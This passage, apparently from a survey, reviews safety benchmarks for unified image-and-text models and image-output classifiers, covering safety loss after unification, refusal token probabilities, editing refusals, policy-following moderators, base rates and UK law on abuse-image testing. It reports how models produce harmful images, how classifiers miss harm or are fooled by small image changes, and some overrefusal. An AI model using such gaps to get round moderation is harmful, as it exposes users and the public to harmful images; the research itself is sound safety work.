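People and judges rated the images almost alike, but people rated the text as riskier than the judges did. In the human ratings, the gap between text and images is clear for GPT-5, small for Gemini and absent for Qwen. The Gemini and Qwen rows each combine two models, one for text and one for images, so they describe a company's products more than a single model.

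GPT-5 had by far the safest text and also the clearest gap. That makes sense, because a model needs some text safety before that safety can fail to carry over to other tasks.

### Refusals by the model and blocks by the system

When the two commercial systems declined to produce harmful text, GPT-5 mostly did so through a model refusal and Gemini mostly through a system block. When either system declined an image request, Lee and colleagues saw only system blocks.

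This suggests that GPT-5's trained refusals block most of the harmful requests it stops in text but few of those it stops in images, where separate filters do most of the blocking. The evidence is indirect, because outside testers see only what the interface returns. Software that expects an image might discard a written refusal and return an error, which testers would count as a system block.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether a model recognises its own unsafe output. After a model produced an output $y_j$ for request $x_j$, they asked it whether the output was unsafe. With $S(y_j)=1$ if the model said yes and $R(y_j)=1$ if an external judge did, the self-awareness score is the share of cases in which the two agree:

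$$\text{SAS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[R(y_j)=S(y_j)\big].$$

Most of the stronger models scored around 60%. Lee and colleagues conclude that models sometimes recognise harm and produce it anyway, but these scores are weak evidence for that. The judges found about 61% of BAGEL's images unsafe, so BAGEL could score 61% by calling every image unsafe. GPT-5 also had a low score, even though answering "safe" every time would have matched the judges on about 70% of image requests and over 90% of text requests. Its low score would therefore have to come largely from calling harmless outputs unsafe. Separate rates for missed harm and false alarms would have been more informative.

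### What remains of the backbone's safety training

Uni-SafeBench examines whether a language model keeps its safety training when developers turn it into a unified model. Peng and colleagues collected 2,939 harmful requests for three generation tasks (630 for text, 390 for images and 229 for edits) and four tasks in which the model answers a question about a picture.

The automated judge works in two stages. The first summarises what the user is trying to obtain. The second labels the response twice. For contextual safety, it sees the summary and the response, and answers "safe", "unsafe" or "refusal". For intrinsic safety, it sees only the response, and answers "safe" or "unsafe". A response counts as safe only if it passes both checks:

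$$y_{\text{ctx}}\in\{\text{safe},\text{refusal}\}\quad\text{and}\quad y_{\text{int}}=\text{safe}.$$

The 630 text requests allow a direct comparison, because the original language models can answer them too.

| Model | Language model it started from | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | – | 98.1% |
| Show-o2 | Qwen2.5-7B | 89.4% |
| Tar-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 66.0% |
| BAGEL | Qwen2.5-7B | 51.4% |
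| Qwen2.5-1.5B | – | 96.5% |
| Tar-1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 87.6% |
| Harmon | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 79.7% |

Every unified model was less safe than its backbone, by 9 to 47 percentage points. General forgetting does not explain why some models lost more safety than others. Show-o2 kept more of Qwen2.5's safety than BAGEL did, even though its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell to 49.9%, while BAGEL's fell only from 74.1% to 66.7%. Larger size did not prevent the loss either, since the larger Tar model lost 32 points and the smaller one lost 9.

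Janus-Pro probably had little safety to lose, because it started from a base model without safety training. It gave safe responses to 63.5% of the text requests, close to the 64.8% for DeepSeek-VL-Base, which started from the same model and also had no safety training. Peng and colleagues count Janus-Pro as another case of lost safety because it scored lower than DeepSeek-VL-Chat, which gave safe responses to 97.8%.

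According to Peng and colleagues, developers of current unified models generally don't repeat safety training after adding image generation. Chameleon's developers did include safety examples. The model gave safe responses to 99.8% of the text requests and refused more than 90% of the harmful requests in each of the four question-answering tasks. But it scored only 24.5% on a general test of image understanding, so it may refuse too much. Peng and colleagues could not test its image generation.

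The size of the loss also depends on how the requests are worded. Qwen2.5-VL, a version of Qwen2.5 that can read images, gave contextually unsafe responses to 1.0% of the text requests in Uni-SafeBench, but its attack success rate on UniSAFE's text-only requests was 48.7%. Uni-SafeBench extends an older collection of openly harmful instructions, while UniSAFE's requests are worded to sound ordinary. BAGEL's rate on the same UniSAFE task was 54.5%, only about six points higher than Qwen2.5-VL's. BAGEL seems to have lost mainly the ability to refuse openly harmful requests, since Qwen2.5-VL was already much less safe on the less obvious ones.

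Developers can avoid the loss of safety on text tasks by freezing the language model, but this does not teach the image generator to refuse. BLIP3-o keeps Qwen2.5-VL frozen and trains only the image generator. Its attack success rates on UniSAFE's text tasks were 47.7%, 47.5% and 44.7%, almost the same as Qwen2.5-VL's 48.7%, 47.3% and 43.6%. But it still produced the harmful picture for 61.6% of text-to-image requests.

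### A possible mechanism: the first token of the reply

Refusal training works largely by making a refusal the likely start of a reply. Peng and colleagues therefore measured how three models distributed probability over the first token when they received the 630 harmful text requests. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i.$$

If the model is certain of the next token, $H$ is 0. If it chooses evenly among $n$ tokens, $H=\ln n$, so we can read $e^H$ as the number of equally likely options.

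| Measurement | Qwen2.5-7B | Tar-7B | BAGEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy $H$ | 0.097 | 0.537 | 2.880 |
| Equally likely options, $e^H$ | 1.1 | 1.7 | 18 |
| Probability of the likeliest token | 97.1% | 85.7% | 28.7% |
| Total probability of refusal tokens | 94.2% | 17.3% | 0.002% |
| Refusal margin | +7.5 | −6.4 | −11.9 |

The refusal margin compares refusal tokens with the alternatives and is positive when the refusal tokens score higher. If the margin is a difference between natural log probabilities, as is common, a refusal token was about 1,900 times as likely as the top alternative in Qwen2.5 and about 150,000 times less likely in BAGEL.

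Peng and colleagues suggest that learning to generate varied output flattens the model's token distribution, so that a refusal no longer dominates. BAGEL fits this account, but Tar-7B fits less well because its distribution is still fairly sharp. It puts 86% of the probability on one token, but that token usually doesn't begin a refusal. A model can evidently stop refusing without its distribution becoming much flatter.

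The first token also predicts the finished reply imperfectly. Qwen2.5 assigned 94% of the first-token probability to refusal tokens, but the judge labelled only 27% of its replies as explicit refusals and most of the others as safe. This is perhaps because some tokens on the refusal list, such as "I", also begin ordinary sentences, or because the judge labelled polite refusals as safe answers. BAGEL assigned almost no probability to refusal tokens, yet about half its replies were safe.

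These measurements show that the models differ, but not which part of their training caused the difference. Turning a language model into a unified one changes its architecture, training data and objectives, and updates many of its weights. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this and use "unification-induced safety degradation" to describe the whole process. Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training, so learning to generate images may not be the cause. A more controlled experiment would train three copies of Qwen2.5 for the same length of time, one on more text, one on text and reading images, and one on text and both reading and generating images. If only the third became less safe, that would point to image generation as the cause.

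### Why refusals in text might not reach the drawing side

A model could refuse to write harmful content but still draw it. One reason to expect this is modal aphasia, the gap that Aerni and colleagues found between what a model can draw and what it can describe. *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (2026) reports that knowledge transfer between image generation and text answers was also limited, even after extra training in text. Training on sequences that mix images and text improved the average result in all three models tested, though not on every task, and much of the benefit came from having the model generate the images in those sequences. The study concerns facts, but if safety training transfers in a similar way, developers would need safety examples in which the model has to choose whether to draw.

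Text models and image generators seem to represent harm in at least partly compatible ways. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) took safety directions from text models such as Mistral-7B, mapped them onto the internal signals of separate image generators, and used them to steer generation. This reduced unsafe images on the I2P prompts in several generators, including Qwen-Image and two versions of FLUX.1. In Z-Image-Turbo, however, stronger steering quickly made the images match their prompts less well. Safety directions from a text model can therefore help make an image generator safer when researchers deliberately connect the two, but this doesn't show that a unified model would make the connection on its own.

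In Uni-SafeBench, none of the open unified models explicitly refused any text-to-image request. However, their software usually starts the image itself, as in Janus-Pro's standard image mode. The judge's instructions for image responses also offer only the labels "safe" and "unsafe", so a model that always returns an image scores zero for refusals. The zero therefore describes the models as people usually run them and doesn't show whether they would refuse if the software didn't start the image.

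### Judging a picture with and without the request

Three annotators labelled a sample of responses from all seven tasks to check the automated judge. The judge matched their labels on 94.4% of contextual labels and 93.7% of intrinsic ones. For edited images, agreement was 93.01% when the judge was given a summary of the user's intent, but only 79.91% when it was given just the finished picture.

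Part of this drop comes from disagreement among the annotators. When they judged the picture alone, they agreed with each other less about edits (0.63, corrected for chance) than across all tasks (0.74). A request to make someone look injured may add only a faint mark, and without seeing the request it is hard to tell whether the mark means anything. For ordinary text-to-image requests, knowing the intent made no difference, and the judge agreed with people about 92% of the time either way. A text-to-image model has to put the whole harmful scene into the picture, while an edit may change one detail whose meaning depends on what was there before.

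Peng and colleagues then repeated part of the evaluation with a judge almost 30 times larger than the original. The table shows the share of responses that each judge rated contextually unsafe.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | BAGEL |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful text | 0.8% to 1.4% | 46.3% to 49.0% |
| Text-to-image | 19.1% to 43.2% | 20.7% to 39.9% |
| Editing | 45.4% to 49.8% | 50.2% to 61.3% |

With the larger judge, the results for text hardly changed, so BAGEL's loss of safety relative to its backbone does not depend on the choice of judge. The unsafe rate for text-to-image requests roughly doubled. Peng and colleagues take this as a sign that their original figures may understate the risk, but the larger judge could equally be too strict. The original judge agreed with people on 92% of text-to-image responses and with the larger judge on about 74%. If those figures hold for the same images,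 the larger judge can agree with people on at most about 82% of them.

Under either judge, Gemini was far safer than BAGEL in text but about as unsafe in text-to-image generation. This is stronger evidence than UniSAFE's Gemini results that safety in text did not carry over, because a single Gemini model handled both tasks. No other commercial model in Uni-SafeBench could provide such evidence. Peng and colleagues did not test GPT-4o on images and listed its image interface as unavailable, although OpenAI had introduced the feature in March 2025. GPT-4o's overall safety rate of 94.6% therefore covers only the five tasks with text output and is not comparable with Gemini's 87.2% across all seven tasks.

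BAGEL was safe on 63.6% of the text-to-image requests in Uni-SafeBench and 51.4% of the text requests, but UniSAFE found its images less safe than its text. For open models with weak safety training, whether images or text are safer seems to depend on the test. For GPT-5 and Gemini, images were less safe than text in every test that covered both.

### Do systems react to the words or to the picture?

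Image editing takes a picture as well as an instruction, so a system might refuse because of either or both. In Uni-SafeBench, the unified model JanusFlow answered safely in 50.5% of cases when both the picture and the question were harmful, but in 19.3% when only the picture was harmful. Harmful wording apparently triggered what remained of the model's safety training. But the two sets of requests came from different sources, so the pictures differed too.

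A newer benchmark, from *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), removes that problem by pairing each of 660 images, half of them unsafe, with the same nine instructions. Three were neutral, such as adjusting the brightness. Three asked the system to reduce harm, for instance by blurring sensitive details, and three asked it to add or emphasise harmful content. The table shows how often two commercial systems blocked the request.

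| Uploaded image | Instruction | Gemini | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Neutral | 10.6% | 6.8% |
| Unsafe | Neutral | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Unsafe | Reduce harm | 20.2% | 20.5% |
| Safe | Harmful | 86.9% | 81.5% |
| Unsafe | Harmful | 87.3% | 81.7% |

An unsafe picture raised the refusal rate for neutral edits by about 14 to 16 percentage points, while a harmful instruction raised it by about 75. Once the instruction was harmful, the picture made almost no difference. Both systems also blocked requests to obscure harmful content nearly as often as requests to brighten it, so they did not reliably consider the picture and the instruction together. Yang and colleagues suspect that GPT reacts to particular words. It refused every request with one harmful instruction and allowed 33% of those with another, although OpenAI's moderation tool gave the two instructions the same risk score.

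Allowing a neutral edit is sometimes reasonable. A newspaper may need to adjust the brightness of a war photograph, and the violent image exists whether or not the system edits it. Yang and colleagues accept that the right response depends on the service. They recorded only whether a system returned an image and did not judge what it showed.

Sexual content was the exception, because both models allowed far fewer edits to unsafe images than to safe ones. Across all nine instructions, Gemini allowed 65.2% of edits to safe images and 24.4% of edits to unsafe ones, while GPT allowed 60.4% and 14.8%. For hate, GPT allowed a slightly higher share of edits to unsafe images (68.1%) than to safe ones (65.9%). Lee and colleagues likewise found that models resisted requests for sexual images better than requests for violent ones. Yang and colleagues attribute the stronger protection against sexual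 content to long experience with nudity detectors. If they are right, image safety comes mainly from tools that developers built for images, and text refusals contribute little.

### Are newer and more capable models safer?

Most of the models in these tests are now old. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists system cards for GPT-6 models and ChatGPT Images 2.6, the successors to GPT-5 and to GPT-4o's image generation. *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (2026) compares newer image models, including Google's Nano Banana 2 and Alibaba's Qwen-Image-3.0. Even Yang and colleagues, who published in November 2026, tested the older Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1 Mini. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* system card, from April 2026, describes separate classifiers for uploaded images, so its newer systems may check the picture more closely.

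Lee and colleagues argue that more capable models are less safe. They report a correlation of 0.53 between a model's GenEval score and its attack success rate for images, and one of 0.96 between its MMMU score and its attack success rate for text. Both correlations are based on four models: Show-o, Janus-Pro, BAGEL and UniWorld-V1. Recalculating them from the published scores and rates gives −0.28 for images and 0.90 for text. The image correlation is negative because the average rates cover different tasks for different models. Show-o and Janus-Pro have only a text-to-image rate, while UniWorld-V1's average includes composition and multi-turn editing, where its rates are much lower. Using only the text-to-image rates gives 0.53 again. With four models, a correlation must exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so these figures are weak evidence about unified models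 in general.

A higher attack success rate can partly reflect a more capable model, as Show-o and its successor Show-o2 suggest. The rate on text-only requests rose from 15.5% for Show-o to 54.1% for Show-o2. Lee and colleagues partly blame the change of backbone from Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, to Qwen2.5. But Show-o also scored 0% on requests given as an image, with every response rated harmless and none counted as a refusal. It probably could not carry out such requests.

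*FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 newer image generators, including GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2. It used 669 prompts for pictures that are harmful because of what people could do with them, such as a forged record, a diagram of a dangerous procedure or a cheerful poster with unsafe medical advice. The generators refused 2.45% of the prompts on average, and GPT Image 2 refused the most, at 5.38%. Three multimodal models rated the resulting pictures from 1 to 5 on how usable they were for the harmful purpose, and GPT Image 2 also had the highest average rating, 4.20.

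Across the 11 generators, those that followed prompts more closely tended to produce more harmful pictures (rank correlation 0.96). This is stronger evidence than a comparison of four models, but part of the correlation is built in, because the same judges scored both qualities on the same pictures, and a picture that omits half the prompt can hardly serve the purpose the prompt describes. The correlation also doesn't account for refusals, because the researchers scored only the pictures that a generator produced.

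These prompts test an area that safety developers have neglected, and the low refusal rates may not apply to gore or nudity. The harms they cover, such as instructions and false documents, usually also exist in writing, and chat models have had years of training to refuse them. In a separate comparison of 100 pairs, five people rated the picture as more useful for the harmful purpose than a text version of the same content, especially for fabricated evidence and fake interfaces. The results show that newer generators rarely refuse such pictures, but Zhu and colleagues did not send the prompts to the same companies' chat models, so the study does not show how often those models would refuse the same content in words.

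## How do output classifiers decide whether an image may be shown?

If a generator produces a harmful image, the output classifier can still block it. The classifier scores the finished image and blocks it if the score passes a threshold. Some classifiers compare the image with a stored list of concepts, some learn from labelled examples, and the newest are vision-language models that receive a written policy along with the image.

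Let TP be the number of unsafe images a classifier blocks, FN the unsafe images it lets through, FP the safe images it blocks, and TN the safe images it lets through. Then

$$\text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{false positive rate}=\frac{FP}{FP+TN}.$$

Recall is the share of unsafe images the classifier blocks. Precision is the share of blocked images that are unsafe, and the false positive rate is the share of safe images the classifier blocks. Many studies combine precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one number, $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$, which is high only when both are high.

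### Comparing an image with stored concepts

The safety checker built into Stable Diffusion relies on CLIP, whose two encoders give matching pictures and descriptions similar vectors. The checker stores a vector $c_k$ for each of 20 concepts, such as "nude" and "porn". When an image $x$ is finished, the program computes its vector $e(x)$ and applies this rule:

$$\text{block } x \quad\text{if}\quad \frac{e(x)\cdot c_k}{\lVert e(x)\rVert\,\lVert c_k\rVert} > \tau_k \ \text{ for at least one concept } k.$$

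The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and it rises as they point in more similar directions. The checker needs no labelled images of its own, because CLIP has already learned how words relate to pictures. But it only checks for the concepts on its list, so a checker with a list of sexual concepts won't flag a picture of a stabbing.

*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested this checker and seven other classifiers on about 10,000 hand-labelled images in 11 categories of harm. Roughly half were real images from the web, and the rest came from Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated images. On sexual content, the checker's F1 was 0.833 for real images and 0.727 for generated ones.

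Q16, which several of the erasure and guidance studies used to judge images, replaces the hand-picked words with two learned vectors, one for morally positive images and one for morally negative ones. Its developers tuned the vectors on 2,941 labelled photographs. Q16 covers many more harms than the Stable Diffusion checker, but it doesn't cover sexual content. Its F1 score ranged from 0.475 for harassment to 0.784 for shocking images.

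### Learning from labelled images

NudeNet classifies an image as explicit or not explicit. A companion detector marks exposed body parts, and researchers used it to count them in the erasure experiments. The classifier was trained on about 160,000 automatically labeled images. The table compares its F1 score on the sexual images in UnsafeBench with those of four other classifiers.

| Classifier | Images it learned from | F1, real images | F1, generated images |
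|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion checker | None of its own | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| LAION's detector | Real images from the web | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | About 160,000 real images | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| MultiHeaded | 800 generated images | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| GPT-4V, a general model | Not specialised for safety | 0.866 | 0.827 |

NudeNet performed worst, even though it was built only to detect nudity. It dates from 2019, before the Stable Diffusion checker, and is the only one of the first four classifiers not built on CLIP. MultiHeaded was trained on only 800 images, but they were generated, and it beat every other specialised classifier on generated images. Qu and colleagues attribute much of this pattern to differences in style and layout between generated images and photographs. Developers of classifiers for generator output should therefore include generated images in the training set.

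Nudity detectors have also performed poorly in other tests. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) reports an accuracy of 74.7% to 78.3% for a "Nude Detector" on three sets of images. It defines accuracy as the share of nude images in which the detector found at least one exposed part, which is recall, so the detector found no exposed parts in about a quarter of the nude images.

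Qu and colleagues found that small, deliberately chosen changes to an image could mislead every classifier they tested for robustness, although those built on large pretrained models were generally harder to mislead.

### Giving the classifier a written policy

Unlike a nudity detector, a vision-language model can, at least in principle, apply a rule such as "nudity is allowed in medical teaching", because the rule is part of its input. The classifier in *LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) works this way. Its policy lists nine categories of harm, with what an image may and may not contain under each. The model returns a rating (safe or unsafe), a category and a written reason.

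The dataset has 5,466 examples, 4,571 of them for training. People assigned the ratings and categories, and a language model wrote the reasons. To make LlavaGuard's ratings depend on the policy, the team took images that were unsafe under the normal policy, changed the policy to permit their category, and changed the correct answer to "safe".

The larger LlavaGuard model, with 7 billion parameters, had a recall of 91.4% and a precision of 88.0% on the team's own test set of 824 examples. These figures imply that the model caught 329 of 360 unsafe examples and wrongly flagged 45 of 464 safe ones, a false positive rate of 9.7%.

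*ShieldGemma 2* (2025), from Google, describes a model of 4 billion parameters that receives an image and one policy and answers "Yes" (the image violates the policy) or "No". The operator gets a probability instead of a bare verdict:

$$p=\frac{e^{L_{\text{Yes}}/T}+\alpha}{e^{L_{\text{Yes}}/T}+e^{L_{\text{No}}/T}+2\alpha}.$$

$L_{\text{Yes}}$ and $L_{\text{No}}$ are the log probabilities that the model gives to "Yes" and "No", $T$ controls how extreme the score is, and $\alpha$ pulls it toward 0.5. Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" a probability of 0.2. With $T=1$ and $\alpha=0$, the score is $0.6/0.8=0.75$, and with $\alpha=0.1$ it is 0.70. A children's service could block every image that scores above 0.3, while a medical publisher could block only those above 0.9.

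Google trained the model on roughly 10,000 generated images per policy and 120,000 real ones, plus borderline cases designed to expose the mistakes of an earlier classifier. Another Google model, Gemini 2 Flash, supplied the labels. The results on Google's internal benchmark, with about 500 generated images per policy, were:

| Policy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 87.6% | 89.7% | 88.6% |
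| Dangerous content | 95.6% | 91.9% | 93.7% |
| Violence and gore | 80.3% | 90.4% | 85.0% |

On images from UnsafeBench, which Google relabelled to fit its policies, the F1 for sexual content was only 64.2%. The internal benchmark came from Google's own image pipeline, so it probably resembled the training data more than UnsafeBench did. The choice of test also matters for LlavaGuard, whose precision for violence was 39.8% on Google's benchmark with Google's policy.

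OpenAI's safety reasoning model and several classifiers from 2026 also belong to this generation. The 4-billion-parameter model in *SingGuard* (2026) averaged an F1 of 0.914 over six image test sets covering subjects such as pornography, weapons, crime scenes and hateful memes, compared with 0.857 for the best earlier open model.

### Does the classifier follow the policy or only the picture?

When an operator changes the policy, the classifier's decisions should change to match. Helff and colleagues tested this on examples in which they had changed the policy to permit the image. The correct answer to all of these is "safe", so a classifier that never flags anything gets them all right. Llama Guard 3 Vision, a Meta model designed to moderate conversations, missed more than 99% of the unsafe images in their test, yet its published scores imply that it answered all the policy-change examples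 correctly.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test that a classifier can't pass by ignoring the policy. It pairs each of 265 images with several policies, or sets of rules, so that nearly every image is allowed under some and forbidden under others. Its Policy Shift Score uses pairs of questions about the same image with opposite correct answers, and gives credit only when the classifier gets both right. A classifier that ignores the policy gives the same answer to both questions, so it scores zero.

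They also trained a classifier of their own on such pairs. Let $q^+$ be the image with a policy that forbids it, $q^-$ the same image with a policy that permits it, and $s$ the model's score for "unsafe". One part of the training loss is

$$L_{\text{pair}}=\max\big(0,\; m-[\,s(q^+)-s(q^-)\,]\big).$$

The loss reaches zero only when the forbidding policy raises the score by at least the margin $m$. If $m=1$ and the score is 2.0 under the forbidding policy and 1.5 under the other, the loss is 0.5. Because the image is identical in both cases, the model can lower this loss only by using the policy text. Without this term, the average F1 of the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 76.9% to 59.2%.

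In the table, "familiar" policies come from the family used to train PolicyShiftGuard, and "new" ones do not. Always answering "safe" would give an accuracy of about 50%.

| System | Accuracy, familiar policies | Accuracy, new policies | Policy Shift Score | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88.0% | 90.0% | – | – |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86.3% | 69.9% | 72.1% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.1% | 78.3% | 50.6% | 5.96 |
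| GPT-5.4 | 66.6% | 68.9% | 45.5% | 1.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.1% | 53.5% | 18.8% | 1.07 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 51.4% | 50.2% | 4.5% | 0.13 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 52.0% | 50.7% | 1.6% | 0.28 |

The older specialised classifiers' accuracy was close to chance. The test puts ShieldGemma 2 at a particular disadvantage, because Google trained it on three policies and designed it to receive one at a time, while each question here contains seven. Song and colleagues report that their model surpasses Gemini, but its average accuracy is higher only because it does better on familiar policies. An operator who wrote a new policy without retraining the classifier would have got more correct decisions from Gemini, though more slowly.

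*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) presents SafeGuard-VL, a model that first learns to understand unsafe content and then learns to judge it against a policy. In Song and colleagues' tests, it did well on UnsafeBench, with an F1 of 62.4%, but its Policy Shift Score was 4.0%. This suggests that a model can be good at detecting unsafe images without reliably applying the policy it is given.

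### Why most blocked images can be harmless

Suppose a service generates one million images, one in a thousand of which is unsafe, and its classifier has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. The classifier blocks 950 of the 1,000 unsafe images and misses 50. It also blocks 9,990 of the 999,000 safe images. Only about 9% of the 10,940 blocked images are unsafe.

With $\pi$ as the share of images that are unsafe, $r$ as recall and $f$ as the false positive rate,

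$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}.$$

Precision therefore depends on how common unsafe images are, and they make up a far larger share of test sets than of most services' images. In LlavaGuard's test set, 44% of the examples were unsafe. With the same recall and false positive rate, LlavaGuard's precision would fall from 88% on that test set to just under 1% on the imaginary service.

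That is too pessimistic for ordinary pictures, because a safety test set contains many difficult cases. When Helff and colleagues ran LlavaGuard on the 1.3 million photographs in ImageNet, a standard research collection, it flagged 1.5% of them, and some of those were unsafe. It also flagged about 1% of the images that Friedrich and colleagues' models generated from safe prompts. The 1% in the example is therefore realistic for this kind of classifier.

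To make half of the blocks correct without losing recall, the operator of the imaginary service would have to cut the false positive rate to just under 0.1%. Raising the threshold lowers that rate but lets more unsafe images through. The operator could instead send the 10,940 flagged images to a second, slower classifier and block only those it also flags. If both classifiers had the same error rates and made independent errors, the second would flag about 900 unsafe images and 100 safe ones, so 90% of the final blocks would be correct.

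However, different classifiers' mistakes are usually related. If one classifier mistakes a cake knife in a birthday picture for a weapon, another may well do the same. Q16 and GPT-4V work in quite different ways, but in UnsafeBench they both missed the same 58 hateful images.

### What a finished picture cannot show

A classifier that receives only the finished image cannot detect some harms. It can estimate how much skin the image shows, but not whether the person shown agreed to it. A picture of a woman in a bikini may be a holiday snapshot, or a user may have made it by asking a model to undress a colleague. Tech Policy Press' *The Policy Implications of Grok's Mass Digital Undressing Spree* discusses a wave of images of the second kind from Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI.

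Identity is also hard to determine from an image. A classifier might recognise a famous politician, but it can't tell a private individual from an invented face. A generated person has no date of birth, so the classifier can only estimate how old the figure looks.

A classifier that also receives the request and the original photograph can detect that an edit has removed clothing. The request may also include the person's name or the purpose of the picture. In Uni-SafeBench, the judge's ratings of edited images matched people's ratings more often when it was given the user's intent.

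Even with more context, a classifier can't always tell whether the person pictured has consented or what the user intends. The woman who uploaded a photograph of her father for a birthday card never said that he had agreed, and few users would. Someone with bad intentions can also leave them out of the request. An operator therefore needs a rule that doesn't depend on knowing whether the person consented, such as refusing to undress any real person.

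### What the extra checking costs

Small classifiers are fast. LlavaGuard's smaller, 0.5-billion-parameter version takes 0.075 seconds per image on one A100, a data-centre processor. At that speed, checking every image once at the volume OpenAI reports for its tools, 4 billion a week, would take about 500 of these processors running around the clock. Qu and colleagues spent about $20 and 50 minutes per 1,000 images using GPT-4V. At that price, the same volume would cost $80 million a week. Prices have changed since 2024, but the comparison explains why operators don't send every picture to the most capable model.

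A classifier has more to process when it checks the request along with the image. Song and colleagues timed decisions about single images, but checking an edit requires processing at least two images, plus the conversation if the user has revised the picture several times. ShieldGemma 2 was not designed for such sequences of text and images. Llama Guard 4 accepts text and images together, according to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), which presents a classifier for text, images, video and audio.

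Written reasoning takes longer still and does not always help. Reasoning before answering raised the Policy Shift Score of one version of Qwen3.5 from 18.6% to 29.8%, but increased the time per decision from 0.12 to 13 seconds. When Song and colleagues trained their own model to reason first, its average F1 was 64.6%, compared with 76.9% for the version that answered in about five tokens. Reasoning seems to help general models with no training on the task more than specialised ones.

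Checking the image before it is finished could save some of this time. *InGuard* (2026) combines a prompt classifier with a detector that checks an estimate of the final image partway through generation, much like Han and Lee's safety probe. On five open generators, the system reached a safety rate of 97.9% to 98.8% and interfered with harmless requests 57.5% to 73.5% less than an outside filter. But its classifiers use the generator's internal signals, so developers have to adapt them to each new generator.

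### When people and classifiers disagree

Accuracy figures treat human labels as the truth, but people often disagree about what is unsafe. For UnsafeBench, two of the researchers labelled every image and a third voted where they differed. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.47. Kappa corrects for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected from guessing. If guessing alone would produce agreement on half of the images, a kappa of 0.47 means that people actually agree on 73.5%. Small differences between classifiers on such a test mean little.

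Different policies also produce different labels. When Google relabelled part of UnsafeBench, it labelled many images safe that Qu and colleagues had labelled unsafe. So few dangerous or violent images remained that Google compared classifiers on those two categories by false positive rate instead of F1. ShieldGemma 2's rates were 11.3% and 4.1%, respectively.

Classifiers disagree with each other for similar reasons. Q16 flagged more than 40,000 ImageNet photographs, while LlavaGuard flagged about 20,000. After inspecting the images, Helff and colleagues concluded that Q16 did not distinguish harmless pictures of weapons from illegal ones. By contrast, LlavaGuard placed 36,000 photographs in its category for weapons and drugs but rated only 11,000 of them unsafe.

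A single score such as F1 doesn't show whether a classifier mostly misses unsafe images or mostly flags safe ones. On hateful images in UnsafeBench, Q16 had a higher F1 than GPT-4V (0.533 versus 0.423) but missed more of the hateful images (30.6% versus 14.4%). GPT-4V's F1 was lower because it flagged 42.5% of the safe images, compared with 16.6% for Q16. An operator who worries most about missing hateful images might still choose GPT-4V, provided people review what it blocks.

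These disagreements also affect research on safer generators, because that research uses classifiers to score generated images. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) scored the same images with a vision-language model and with NudeNet or Q16, and warns that their verdicts can differ because each tool starts flagging images at a different level of severity. It raised NudeNet's threshold to 0.8 to offset false alarms. It also points out that a method that ruins the images gets a misleadingly low unsafe rate, because a meaningless blur contains no nudity.

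### Culture and writing inside the picture

Anyone can usually recognize nudity and violence, but recognizing other harms requires knowledge of local laws or culture. Cannabis is legal in some countries and illegal in others, and an image that offends one religious community may mean nothing to people elsewhere. Song and colleagues included policies on cultural and religious sensitivity, but most of their policies are in English, so their results provide little evidence about moderation in other languages.

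Hateful images often depend on a symbol or on a joke that combines a picture with a caption. Qu and colleagues found neo-Nazi and antisemitic symbols among the images that both Q16 and GPT-4V classified as safe. Hateful memes were also difficult, and no model tested in *SingGuard* had an F1 above 0.87 on them. A smiling face and an ordinary sentence can be harmless separately but insulting together, so the classifier has to read the words, recognise the picture and work out what they mean in combination.

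Google states that ShieldGemma 2 does not cover harm from text laid over an image. This gap matters more as generators get better at producing text in images. Zhu and colleagues' tests included cheerful posters in which only the text, which gave unsafe medical advice, was alarming. Song and colleagues found that classifiers have more difficulty with text inside images, private information, brands and regulated goods than with nudity and violence.

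### Legal limits on testing for child sexual abuse material

None of the accuracy figures above comes from a test on child sexual abuse material. Qu and colleagues state that their dataset contains none, and possessing it is a crime even for most researchers. Police databases of known images don't help detect newly generated ones. The UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that border officers' scans against the national database find only images already in it.

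British law also made it risky to test the generators. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (November 2025) reported that developers could be criminally liable for creating and possessing child abuse images even when testing a model's safety. That month the government proposed letting "authorised testers" check models before release, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*.

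The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April 2026. It creates an offence of making or possessing a model adapted to generate abuse images, though the offence did not take effect immediately. The factsheet also describes a "Technology Testing Defence", which covers an organisation only after a minister has permitted it to possess such models for purposes such as testing.

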